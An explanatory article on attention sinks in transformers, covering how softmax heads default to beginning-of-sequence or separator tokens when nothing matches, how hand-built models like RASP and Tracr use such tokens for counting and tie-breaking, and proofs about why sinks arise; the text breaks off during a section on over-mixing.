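# Special tokens as default targets and tie-breakers in transformer attention

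## What an attention head does when no token matches

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. The basic version of BERT, an influential early model from Google, has 144 heads, and newer models have many more.

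Researchers usually describe an attention head by the kind of token it attends to. One head in BERT connects direct objects to their verbs, and heads in many models attend to an earlier copy of the current word. These descriptions don't cover the common case in which the text contains no matching token. The head's attention weights must still sum to one, so its attention goes to other tokens, often ones that carry little information about the text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) observed this with BERT's separator token in *What Does BERT Look At?*, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) observed it with the first few tokens of the input in larger models such as Llama 2 in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

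### How a head computes its output

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. The heads of a layer work in parallel. Each one reads the residual stream at some positions and adds what it has read to the stream at another.

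From the residual-stream vector x at each position, a head makes three shorter vectors by multiplying x with learned matrices. The query, W_Q x, encodes what would be relevant to this position. The key, W_K x, encodes what this position has to offer to others. The value, W_V x, is the material that other positions receive if they attend here. For a query at position i, the head then computes:

```
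score(i, j)  = query(i) · key(j) / √d
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))
output(i)    = W_O Σⱼ weight(i, j) value(j)
```

The dot product in the top line is large when the query and key point in the same direction, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The middle line is the softmax, which turns attention scores into attention weights. The bottom line takes a weighted average of the values, and the matrix W_O converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. In models that generate text, the sums run over position i and all earlier positions, while in BERT they run over the whole input.

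The formula splits into two largely independent halves. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens the head attends to, and Elhage and colleagues call this half the QK circuit. W_V and W_O, the OV circuit, determine what the head copies from those tokens. A token can therefore receive nearly all of a head's attention and still contribute almost nothing if the OV circuit maps it to a vector close to zero.

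### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Attention scores can be any real numbers, but softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to exactly one for each query. It does this by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Subtracting 100 from every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the weights unchanged. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so a head cannot indicate that no token matches by giving every token a low score.

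A hypothetical attention head at the pronoun "she" finds a woman's name earlier in the text. It can attend to ten tokens, and it gives a name a score of 8 and any other token a score of 0. If the text has no name, all ten tokens score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream at "she". The average doesn't indicate to later layers that no name was found. This average is unwanted in a head meant to copy a name, but even attention is useful when the goal is an average. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer parts, produces it by setting the query and key matrices to zero.

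Other weighting functions avoid this problem, which comes from the division in softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) compares softmax with a rule that sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions. When no score is positive, that rule makes every weight zero, so the output is also zero. Most open models use ordinary softmax, though, so their heads need a token they can attend to without doing harm.

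### The tokens that take the leftover attention

Several kinds of token can fill this role. Special tokens come from the tokenizer or the prompt format, not from the text. BERT's input always begins with [CLS] and ends with [SEP], and if it contains two texts, another [SEP] separates them. Models that generate text more often have a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows one at the start of every Llama 3 prompt, and Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer adds one on request. According to Gemma's developer guide *Tokenizer*, input to Google's Gemma models should contain BOS exactly once, at the start.

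Not every model family has a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) lists Llama and Mistral as models whose sequences begin with BOS, and Qwen and Pythia as models whose sequences do not. *Key Concepts*, part of Alibaba's documentation for Qwen, confirms that Qwen has no BOS token. Qwen's developers put an end-of-document marker between documents during training. Their chat format opens each turn with a different marker, so a chat prompt still begins with a special token.

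A model with a BOS token in its vocabulary may not have seen it in first position during training. According to Xiao and colleagues, Llama 2's developers added BOS to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so each chunk began with a mostly random token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that when the training text has no BOS, attention defaults to whatever token comes first, only slightly less strongly. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports strong attention at both positions after BOS was swapped with the token at position 16, so the token and the position each contribute.

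Delimiters are ordinary tokens that mark a boundary, such as full stops, commas and newlines. They are part of the text, but they are frequent and carry little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists strong delimiters along with initial tokens as the usual targets in large language models.

The first position has two advantages as a default target. Every later position can attend to it, which is the reason Xiao and colleagues give for its role. It can attend only to itself, so a BOS token there has the same key and value in every text. A head can therefore learn one response to it during training that applies to any input.

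Xiao and colleagues introduced the name attention sink for a position that receives a large attention weight from most queries, regardless of the text's content. Su and colleagues add that the token must also carry little information, since it is not anomalous for a relevant token to receive a lot of attention. They also count a token as a sink only if the total weight it receives from all queries exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, for which they mention 1,000. Each query's weights sum to one, so the average total is also one, and a text shorter than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink at that setting. The cutoff is a convention, and different cutoffs will give different counts.

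The term "no-op", a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing, describes the head's output. Clark and colleagues speculated that heads might attend to [SEP] as a no-op when their function does not apply. Ran-Milo's strict definition requires the head to write the zero vector. Trained heads only come close to this, so *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes attention to BOS as commonly interpreted as an approximate no-op. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in several models with ordinary softmax and found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in length. Setting it to exactly zero barely changed performance. A constant output would work almost as well as zero, because later layers can learn to subtract it, but a sink whose value vector is large and varies with the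 text would not produce a no-op.

### Two kinds of tie

We put BOS in front of the pronoun head's ten input tokens and give it a score of 4, halfway between the scores of a name and any other word. We assume that BOS has a value vector of zero. The table gives the weights that softmax produces.

| Situation at "she" | BOS | Names | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name, no BOS | – | – | 0.10 |
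| No name | 0.85 | – | 0.015 |
| One name | 0.02 | 0.98 | under 0.001 |
| Two names | 0.01 | 0.49 each | under 0.001 |
| Two names, bonus of 2 for the nearer | 0.002 | 0.88 nearer, 0.12 farther | under 0.001 |
| One name, BOS score raised to 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |

When no token matches, the ten irrelevant words each score 0 and BOS scores 4. The exponential of 0 is 1 and the exponential of 4 is about 54.6, so BOS receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 10), or about 0.85, of the attention weight. The words share the rest, so the head still outputs their average, but at about 15 percent of the size it would have without BOS. When a name does appear, its score of 8 has an exponential of about 2,981, and BOS keeps only 0.02 of the weight, so the default takes very little attention away from the name.

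Elhage and colleagues describe the same behaviour in induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the special token at the start and do nothing. A designer could choose another fallback, such as outputting the current symbol, as Yang and colleagues do in their recipe for an induction head.

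A different problem arises when several tokens match. If "Ann" and "Mary" are both in context, each gets an attention weight of 0.49, and the head copies an even blend of the two. The blend may do no harm if both matches are mentions of Ann, because the head copies roughly the same thing from each. BOS can't break the tie between different names, since it scores below both and would give the head nothing to copy even if it scored highest. The choice has to depend on something other than content, usually position. Adding 2 to the nearer name's attention score raises its weight to 0.88.

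In the general method Yang and colleagues describe, the designer adds a term to each score that rises or falls with position and is smaller than the gap between the best score and the next best. A bonus of 9 would be too large, because an irrelevant word with the bonus would outscore a more distant name and take 0.73 of the weight. Even the modest bonus takes weight from BOS if it goes to the nearest token regardless of content. With no name in view, that token scores 2, and BOS's weight drops from 0.85 to 0.77. The two remedies therefore conflict slightly, and the designer has to balance them in a head that uses both.

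### The BOS score as a threshold

Suppose a candidate token is a doubtful match for the head, such as a surname that might belong to a woman. If BOS scores 4 and the candidate scores 2, the candidate gets a weight of 0.10. Its weight rises to 0.46 if it scores 4, 0.86 if it scores 6, and 0.98 if it scores 8. The candidate has to score roughly as high as BOS before the head copies much from it.

Fu and colleagues express this as a formula. Let L be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the content scores. The share of attention left for content, which is one minus the weight on the sink, equals sigmoid(L − BOS score). The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from zero to one and equals one half when its input is zero. If the sink's value is near zero, the head's output is an ordinary softmax average over the content tokens, multiplied by this share. Ten non-matching tokens give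 an L of 2.3, and a single name among them raises L to just over 8. The example's BOS score of 4 lies between the two, so the head is mostly off without a name and almost fully on with one.

Raising the BOS score to 8 makes the head copy less when there is no name, since BOS then takes more than 0.99 of the weight. But it also cuts the weight on a single matching name from 0.98 to 0.50, even though the name matches the query as well as before and no other word's score has risen. How much the head copies therefore depends on the BOS score as well as on how well names match the query.

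The threshold can differ from word to word. BOS has a fixed key, but its score is the product of that key with the current query, so a head can learn a high BOS score for words that never need a name and a lower one for pronouns. At a word like "under", the head would then stay off even if the context contained three names. BERT's head for direct objects seems to work similarly, with [SEP] as the default. Clark and colleagues found that words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in that head. Some newer models build the threshold into the architecture. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each head has a learned number that replaces the BOS score in the softmax sum and has no value vector.

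L grows with every token the head can see, relevant or not, so the weight on BOS falls as the text gets longer. It is 0.85 with ten irrelevant tokens, 0.35 with 100, and 0.05 with 1,000. To keep it at 0.85, the BOS score would have to rise by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. At 1,000 tokens the score would have to be 8.6, and a single name would then get a weight of only 0.32. A head that has to work over long texts therefore needs a wider gap between the scores of matches and everything else than the eight points in this example.

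## Hand-built transformers that rely on a start token

The pronoun head is a toy example, but researchers have also built whole transformers by setting the weights by hand. We know what each head in such a model does because its weights were chosen to implement a known algorithm. Many of these constructions need BOS. In some, a head attends to BOS when nothing else matches. In others, the attention weight on BOS is the quantity the head is designed to compute.

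### RASP and the empty row

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. Arithmetic and logic operations represent the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Two operations, `select` followed by `aggregate`, represent attention.

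The `select` step compares every query with every key by some rule and records the results in a grid of true and false values, with one row per query. For each row, the `aggregate` step then averages the values at the positions marked true. On the input "hey", for example, a program can give the letters the values 1, 2 and 3 and select all positions before the current one. The third letter gets 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, and the second gets 1. The first letter has nothing before it, so its row is all false and `aggregate` returns a default value, which is 0 unless the programmer chooses another.

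A softmax head has no such default. Weiss and colleagues translate "true" into a high attention score and "false" into a strongly negative one. If every entry in a row is false, softmax therefore spreads attention evenly, as it did for the pronoun head without BOS. The first letter of "hey" would then get 2, the average of all three numbers, instead of the correct value, 0.

This error can make a function's output useless. One function in the paper checks whether a token has already occurred in the input. It selects the earlier copies of the token and averages the constant 1 over them, with a default of 0 if there are none. In "hello", the second "l" gets 1 and every other letter gets 0. With softmax and no BOS token, every letter would get 1, because the average of a constant is the same constant wherever the head attends. The function depends entirely on whether the row of selected tokens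 is empty, and softmax discards that information. A BOS token with a value of 0 fixes this if it receives all the attention when there is no earlier copy and none when there is one.

### How Tracr sets the default

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights without training. RASP allows a position to select no tokens, but the compiled model uses softmax, whose attention weights must sum to 1. Tracr therefore requires a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every input. Matching tokens score 1, BOS scores 0.5, and all other tokens score 0, so BOS gets the most attention only when nothing matches.

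Softmax weights depend on the size of the differences between scores, not just their order. Tracr therefore multiplies all scores by a constant, 100 by default. The inverse of this constant is the softmax temperature, and a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. The pronoun head's scores of 8, 4 and 0 follow the same rule with a multiplier of 8. The table shows the multiplier's effect for inputs with 10 or 1,000 tokens after BOS.

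| Multiplier | Weight on BOS, no match in 10 | Weight on BOS, no match in 1,000 | Weight on the match, one in 10 | Weight on the match, one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

At a multiplier of 100, BOS outweighs a single irrelevant token by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the irrelevant tokens in a text of any realistic length can't noticeably reduce its share of attention. At a multiplier of 1, the head is nearly useless even though its scores are in the right order.

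The BOS score can also change which rule the head follows. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues consider a head that gives each content token one point for each of two tests it passes. With BOS at 1.5, the head reads only tokens that pass both tests, and falls back on BOS if there are none. If the designer changes only the BOS score, lowering it to 0.5, the head reads tokens that pass one test when no token passes both. The content tokens have the same scores in both heads, so those scores alone can't distinguish the two.

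The lower setting still does not give a proper "or", which would weight all passing tokens equally. A token that passes both tests takes nearly all the weight from tokens that pass only one. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, a single head cannot combine two unrelated tests this way, and their compiler omits most such combinations.

### Counting the matches

An ordinary attention head cannot count matching tokens because it averages their values. If each token has a value of 1, the average is 1 whether there are three or thirty. RASP nevertheless has an operation, `selector_width`, that counts the true entries in each row, and Weiss and colleagues show how to build it from `select` and `aggregate`. The simplest version uses the option `assume_bos`, which the programmer sets to promise that the input starts with a BOS token.

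The head gives BOS the same score as a match, so it spreads its attention evenly over the k matches and BOS, with a weight of 1/(k + 1) on each. The value is 1 at BOS and 0 at every other position, so the output is also 1/(k + 1). A feed-forward layer then takes the reciprocal of this number and subtracts one to get k.

With three matches, BOS and the matches share the attention equally, so each gets 0.25. The value is 1 at BOS and 0 at the matches, so the head outputs 0.25. The inverse is 4, and subtracting one for BOS gives 3. With no matches, BOS gets all the attention and the head outputs 1, so the same calculation gives a count of 0 without special treatment.

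This head's QK circuit matches content, but its OV circuit reads only from BOS. So the head's whole output comes from the quarter of its weight on BOS, although on an attention map it would look like an ordinary matching head that leaves that quarter on a default. When all its weight is on BOS, the head writes a 1, which the next layer decodes as "no matches", so this isn't a no-op either.

Weiss and colleagues need one head to count how often each token occurs if there is a BOS token, and two if there is none. Without BOS, the first ordinary token takes its place. At either "l" in "hello", the head attends to both copies of "l" and is also forced to attend to the "h" at the start. The output is 1/3, which decodes to 2. At the "h", the forced position is already a match, so the same calculation gives 0, which is one too few. A second head therefore has to check whether the first token matches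 the current token and, if so, add 1 to the count.

A neutral position gives the model a fixed signal, and the share of it that reaches a query depends on how many other positions the head attended to. Weiss and colleagues offer this as an additional explanation for BERT's attention to separators, which Clark and colleagues had suspected was a no-op. They also trained a small transformer to count with BOS, and its attention closely resembled the hand-written solution.

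The method has a practical limit because the outputs for consecutive counts get closer together as the counts grow. Counts of 3 and 4 produce outputs of 0.25 and 0.20, but counts of 99 and 100 produce 0.0100 and 0.0099. The feed-forward layer therefore needs more precision to separate larger counts. Tracr avoids some of this difficulty by fixing a maximum input length, which lets the compiler list every possible count in advance.

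### Recovering positions from BOS

If every earlier token counts as a match, the same head computes the current token's position. Most transformers get word order from positional encodings, which developers build into the token vectors or the attention scores. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove that a text-generating transformer can compute positions without these encodings, as long as the input starts with BOS. They credit the idea for the proof to RASP and Tracr.

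The construction gives all tokens the same key, so attention does not depend on their content. The query at position t, counting BOS as position 1, attends to t tokens with weight 1/t each. One coordinate of the token vectors is 1 for BOS and 0 for everything else, and the head uses this coordinate as its value. The output is therefore 1/t. At the fifth position, for example, it is 0.2, which a feed-forward layer can convert to 5. A second theorem shows that later layers can use these positions to make an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

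The trick requires that each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a model like BERT, where every position attends to the whole input, they would all compute the same number, one over the input's length. That number can be used to measure length but not to determine order.

A special token is convenient here but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe a construction that needs only a positional signal alternating between 1 and −1. A head averages this signal over all positions up to the current one. The average is 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one, so a feed-forward layer can mark the first position, whatever token is there. Later layers can then use that position in place of BOS.

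### Trained models with a built-in default

People write Tracr's programs by hand, whereas Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, obtain programs through training. They constrain the transformer so that they can convert the trained model into readable Python code, and they call such models Transformer Programs. In the basic version, each attention head reads one variable for its queries and one for its keys, such as the token or its position. The head learns exactly one matching key value for every possible query value, and each query then attends to a single token.

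This design leaves the same two gaps, and the authors close both with fixed rules. If S(i, j) is 1 for a match between query i and key j and 0 otherwise, the rules are:

```
no match:         S(i, first) + (1 − maxⱼ S(i, j))
several matches:  S(i, j) × b(i − j)
```

The first rule changes only the first token's score. If the query has a match somewhere, the maximum is 1 and the rule adds nothing. If it has none, the maximum is 0, so the first token's score rises to 1 and becomes the highest. In the second rule, b is 1 for the neighbouring position and shrinks with distance, so the closest match scores highest. A query's own position gets the smallest factor, to discourage a token from attending to itself.

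One of the learned programs uses the start token as a default. The input alternates letters and numbers, as in "a1b2b2a", and the model must output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, or an "unknown" symbol if the letter is new. One head copies the preceding token to each position. A second head attends to a number whose preceding token was the current letter. If the letter is new, this head attends to the start token instead and copies it, and the final layer can use that copy as a signal that the answer is "unknown". The program made no errors on held-out examples.

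The same program also has something like an off switch for queries that don't need the head, such as those at number tokens. Training had to assign a key value even to these queries, and it paired them all with the padding symbol that fills up short inputs. As long as no padding comes before them, they match nothing and attend to the first token.

Friedman and colleagues built in the default and the preference for the closest match, so the models did not learn either rule through training. Their results show that training can produce working programs that use these rules, at least on short inputs. On the seven tasks from the RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, five programs exceeded 99 percent accuracy. The least accurate program, which lists tokens by frequency and breaks ties by position, reached 76 percent.

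### Breaking ties by position

Ties can cause errors in sorting. A RASP program can sort tokens by counting how many are smaller than each one and using that count as the token's position in the output. For "cbab", the "a" goes to position 0 and the "c" to position 3. Both copies of "b" have one smaller token, so both go to position 1 and nothing goes to position 2. In the next step, the attention row for position 2 is empty, so the head has no token to copy there. Weiss and colleagues prevent this by also counting equal tokens that come earlier, which sends the second "b" to position 2. Tracr's version gets the same effect by adding a small multiple of each token's position to the values it sorts.

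Matching nested brackets is harder. A closing bracket belongs to the last earlier opening bracket at the same depth, and there may be several at that depth. RASP's `select` selects every match, so it can't pick out only the last one. Weiss and colleagues instead number the brackets at each depth and search for the right number, which takes four layers with up to two heads each. With a hypothetical operation that picks the highest-scoring match, three layers with one head each are enough.

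Proofs about what transformers can compute often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score. When several tokens tie for the highest score, leftmost hard attention picks the first, rightmost hard attention picks the last, and average hard attention divides the weight equally among them, which is closest to what softmax does. Yang and colleagues use their tie-breaking term to imitate the leftmost and rightmost versions. For the token at position j, the term is γ/j if the leftmost match should win and −γ/j if the rightmost should, where γ is smaller than the gap between the top score and the next lower one.

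Suppose γ is 0.9 and, before the position term is added, matches score 1 and other tokens score 0. Two matches at positions 3 and 7 then score 0.70 and 0.87, so the later one wins. No other token can outscore a match, because the position term is never positive. Other tokens therefore score at most 0, while a match always scores at least 0.1.

This choice of γ fails if the head also has a default. With BOS at 0.5, as in Tracr, the best and next-best scores differ by only 0.5, so γ must be below 0.5. At γ = 0.9, BOS would drop to −0.4, because it is at position 1 and takes the full penalty. An irrelevant token at position 100 would score higher, at about −0.01. At γ = 0.4, BOS scores 0.1, which is still the highest score when no token matches.

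Under hard attention, any difference in scores settles the tie, but softmax needs a sizeable one. With a γ of 0.9, the scores for matches at positions 100 and 101 differ by less than 0.0001. Even with Tracr's multiplier of 100, softmax would split the weight almost evenly, at 0.502 to 0.498. Giving the later match 99 percent would take a multiplier of roughly 50,000. A proof can use a multiplier that large, but a trained model that reliably picks the latest match probably uses a stronger positional signal.

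### Leftmost and rightmost matches

The direction of the tie-break changes which tasks a transformer can perform. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show that leftmost attention is strictly weaker than rightmost attention in transformers with limited numerical precision and no positional encodings, where each position attends only to the positions before it.

One half of the argument is that rightmost attention can select the token immediately before the current one, but leftmost attention cannot. A rightmost head does this by matching every earlier token and selecting the last match. With the same scores, a leftmost head always selects the first token of the input. No other choice of matches helps, because the preceding token would have to be the first match for every query, and this cannot hold at all positions at once.

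Rightmost attention can also imitate leftmost attention in two steps. A first head marks every position that has a match before it, so the first match is the only one without a mark. A second head then attends to the unmarked match, and since there is only one, the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the result.

These proofs describe a transformer by the languages, or sets of strings, that it can recognise. Models with rightmost attention recognise every language definable in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Models with leftmost attention are limited to the part of that logic that can refer to other positions only as "at some earlier point". The machines corresponding to this part can never return to a state they have left, so they cannot track the latest value of something that switches back and forth, as the flip-flop task requires. In that task, a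 "read" instruction must return whatever followed the most recent "write".

The weakness comes from preferring the farthest match, and the direction in which the model reads determines whether that match is the leftmost or the rightmost. If each position sees only later tokens, the leftmost match is the nearest, so leftmost attention is stronger than rightmost attention.

Jerad and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Li and Cotterell and conclude that, under the same conditions, softmax attention recognises the same languages as leftmost attention. A softmax head without positional information therefore can't be relied on to find the most recent match. They suggest this explains why real transformers have trouble with the flip-flop task, and why adding a penalty that grows with distance helps. Both suggestions are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove either, because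 almost all deployed models have positional encodings and so don't meet its assumptions.

These proofs need no special handling for the case where no position matches, because B-RASP, the formal language that Jerad and colleagues use, builds a default value into every attention step. The default can depend on the current token.

### From possible weights to learned ones

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce errors, may never reach them or may find a different solution that works as well. Lindner and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they compressed their compiled models. They froze the original weights and trained only one matrix, which squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but it stored each token's destination as a single number,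 while the original used a separate coordinate for each possible position. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for interpretability methods, since real models are always more complicated.

The programs that Friedman and colleagues trained also differ from handwritten ones. Weiss and colleagues need two layers with one head each for sorting, while the best trained program uses three layers with eight heads each. In a smaller program that still sorts with over 99 percent accuracy, one head looks for the number 1 when filling early positions and the number 4 when filling later ones. This works often enough on inputs of up to eight tokens, but it is not a sorting algorithm.

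The evidence on positions is less direct. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings and compared their attention with that of models that had encodings. It most resembled the attention of Google's T5, which adds a learned number to each score according to the distance between the two tokens. This fits the theorem that models without positional encodings can represent distances, but similar attention patterns do not show where the distances come from. Testing whether the models count from BOS would require looking for the value 1/t in their early layers.

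## Proofs and theories of why heads need a default

The designers of hand-built transformers chose to rely on BOS, and a different design might have worked without it. For one simple task, however, Ran-Milo proves that every one-layer softmax model that solves it must put nearly all its attention on BOS when it has nothing to output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) consider the whole network instead of a single head. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, they propose that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar as they pass through many layers.

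### A task with one active position

Every input in Ran-Milo's task starts with BOS. One token at a random later position is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Each token is a vector whose first three entries show its type. The remaining entries hold its content, which is a set of independent random numbers, except that BOS has no content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At all other positions, it must output the zero vector.

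If each token carries one number as its content, an input might be BOS, 4, 1, 7, 3, with the 7 as the trigger. The correct content outputs are 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, where the 4 is the average of 4, 1 and 7. Ran-Milo chose this pattern to imitate heads in trained models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS.

The error of a model is the largest distance between output and target at any position of any possible input. For a model whose error is small enough, the theorems give:

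```
Theorem 1 (softmax, one layer)       weight on BOS ≥ 1 − ε  at every non-trigger position
Theorem 2 (softmax, several layers)  weight on BOS ≥ 1 − ε  in at least one layer,

at some non-trigger position after BOS
Theorem 3 (ReLU, one layer)          weight on BOS = 0      is possible with no error at all
```

Here ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε requires a smaller error. Theorems 1 and 2 allow exceptions on a small share of inputs, and Theorem 2 leaves out inputs in which the trigger directly follows BOS.

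Theorem 3 uses ReLU attention, the alternative to softmax that can make every attention weight zero. Here it divides each score by the number of positions so far, not counting BOS. Ran-Milo gives explicit parameters that make the score 1 if the query is the trigger and the key is any token except BOS, and 0 otherwise. A trigger at position 4 gives each of the three tokens after BOS a weight of 1/3, which produces the average. At non-trigger positions, all the attention weights are zero, so the output is zero.

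### Why the weight has to go to BOS

The proof of Theorem 1 starts with the value vector of BOS. At the first position, the head can attend only to BOS and the target is zero, so the OV circuit must map BOS to nearly zero. The proof therefore derives the small value vector from the task instead of assuming it.

Suppose the model's error is at most 0.001, but at some position before the trigger the head gives an ordinary token z a weight of 0.2. The output there must be close to zero, which could happen if the values of several tokens cancelled out. But the same head must also handle a short input that begins with BOS and z. Nothing can cancel z's contribution at the second position of that input, so it must be tiny. In a longer input, the extra tokens add to the softmax denominator, which can only lower the weight on z.

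Ran-Milo uses these facts to show that the weight on z times the length of its value vector is at most four times the error. In the example, the value vector can be no longer than 4 × 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.02, so the OV circuit has removed almost all of z's content.

That is a problem at the trigger, where the target depends on this content. If the sequence is BOS, z, trigger, the target is half of z plus half of the trigger. The head can pass on almost nothing of z, whatever weight it assigns. We can swap z for another crushed token that differs from it in a single content entry. (Such a pair exists in any set of tokens with non-negligible probability, because content is continuous.) The target changes by half the difference between the two tokens, but the output barely changes, so the model has a large error on at least one of the two inputs.

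The swap can also change the weight on the trigger, which shifts the output along the trigger's value vector. This shift could match a change in one content entry, but a single direction can't match changes in two different entries. The proof therefore requires at least two content entries and uses one whose change this shift can't match.

The proof needs an extra step for positions after the trigger, because they could put the leftover weight on the trigger. But when the trigger directly follows BOS, the head must output the trigger itself, so the trigger's value vector can't be small. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no weight, and the argument about ordinary tokens applies to those positions too. Only BOS can take the leftover weight, because no target includes it.

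### Experiments on the same task

Ran-Milo trained models on inputs of 16 tokens, with 16 entries per token, until the largest error in a batch of 128 inputs fell below 0.01. He then tested the one-layer models on 1,000 inputs with the trigger at position 8. The softmax model put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger, and this barely varied between inputs. A model with ReLU attention and otherwise identical settings was about as accurate, but its weight on BOS stayed near zero.

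The experiments add evidence that the theorem doesn't supply, because these sinks appeared at an error for which the proof guarantees nothing. If a head puts a total of 0.1 of its weight on 15 ordinary tokens, at least one of them gets 0.0067 or more. At an error of 0.01, the proof's bound allows that token a value vector of length 6. No token in the task is that long, so the bound doesn't restrict anything.

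The deeper models had residual connections, which the models in the theorems lack. In a softmax model with two layers and two heads per layer, all four heads formed strong sinks. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on BOS, but every layer had at least one head with a strong sink. The ReLU versions of both models had no strong sinks.

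### How far the theorems reach

Training a language model minimises average error, while the theorems concern the worst case. A trained head may write a small unwanted vector at idle positions if later layers can ignore or subtract it, so training favours a default but does not strictly require one.

The task also requires the head to output every content entry of every token except BOS, but a real head outputs less. A head in Llama 3.1 8B maps vectors of 4,096 entries to values of 128, so its OV circuit must discard most of what a token contains. An ordinary token could therefore serve as a default if the head never needs to output its content. Full stops and newlines are plausible candidates, and Theorem 1 does not rule them out in real text.

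Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, criticise a different assumption, that any pair of tokens that can occur in an input can also occur directly after BOS. Their own result drops this assumption and allows for positional encodings. It covers heads that either copy an earlier token or output zero, and it assumes that BOS has a value of zero. An idle head must then attend to BOS if two conditions hold. First, the OV circuit preserves all the directions that the tokens' vectors span, since the head may need to copy any of them. Second, no weighted average of the vectors of the tokens in an input is zero.

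The second condition holds, for example, if all the vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Súkeník and colleagues found this in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, where every other token's vector pointed away from the BOS vector. They also derive a sharper version of Theorem 1, in which, for every input, the weight on content is at most the error times a constant that does not depend on the input's length.

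Theorem 2 is much weaker than Theorem 1. It guarantees only one sink somewhere in the network, and its proof covers only the second position, where a head can attend to BOS or to the token itself. If each layer leaves at least 0.1 of the weight on the token, at least 0.01 of the token's original share survives two layers, but the guaranteed share after 32 layers is only 10⁻³². The proof is therefore informative about a model of that depth only if the model's error is even smaller. The theorem also covers only stacks of attention layers, without the residual connections and feed-forward layers of a real transformer.

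Despite its title, the argument is not limited to softmax. It applies to any attention rule whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and in which an extra token never raises the weight of the others. Ran-Milo therefore expects that penalising attention to BOS, or spreading it out afterwards, would either damage the no-op or push the model to build a new default elsewhere. The argument does not apply to gated attention, because a gate can multiply a head's output by a number close to zero. It also does not apply to GPT-OSS, where a learned number can take nearly all the weight away from the actual tokens.

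*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax is the cause. It traces sinks to massive activations, extremely large values that one layer writes into the first token's vector. These make the token's key almost identical in every text, and heads then attend to it. This explains how a trained model builds its default but leaves open why the model benefits from having one. In the same study, completely removing the sink lowered performance, while moderately weakening it led to an improvement. Both results would fit a default that is useful but sometimes too strong.

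### How repeated averaging blurs tokens

Attention works by averaging, so it can make tokens more alike. In a network made only of attention layers, without residual connections, all token vectors approach their common average exponentially fast as depth increases, an effect called rank collapse. A related problem occurs when a text ends in two copies of the same token, whose vectors can become nearly indistinguishable as the text before them grows. Barbero and colleagues attribute both effects to over-mixing and regard sinks as a way to slow it.

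A small example shows the effect even with residual connections. Tokens A and B follow BOS and are initially perpendicular vectors of equal length, so their cosine similarity is 0 (1 would mean they point the same way). In each layer, A attends only to itself, B divides its attention equally between A and B, and the head adds the resulting average to each token. The similarity is 0.32 after one layer, 0.61 after two and 0.81 after three. If BOS has a value vector of zero and receives 0.9 of each token's attention, the similarity is only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

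To measure mixing in larger networks, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change in token i's input vector can affect token j after L layers. The change can take many routes, moving to a later token in some layers and staying where it is in others. They prove an upper limit:

```
effect of i on j  ≤  Cᴸ × sum over all routes of (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_L)
```

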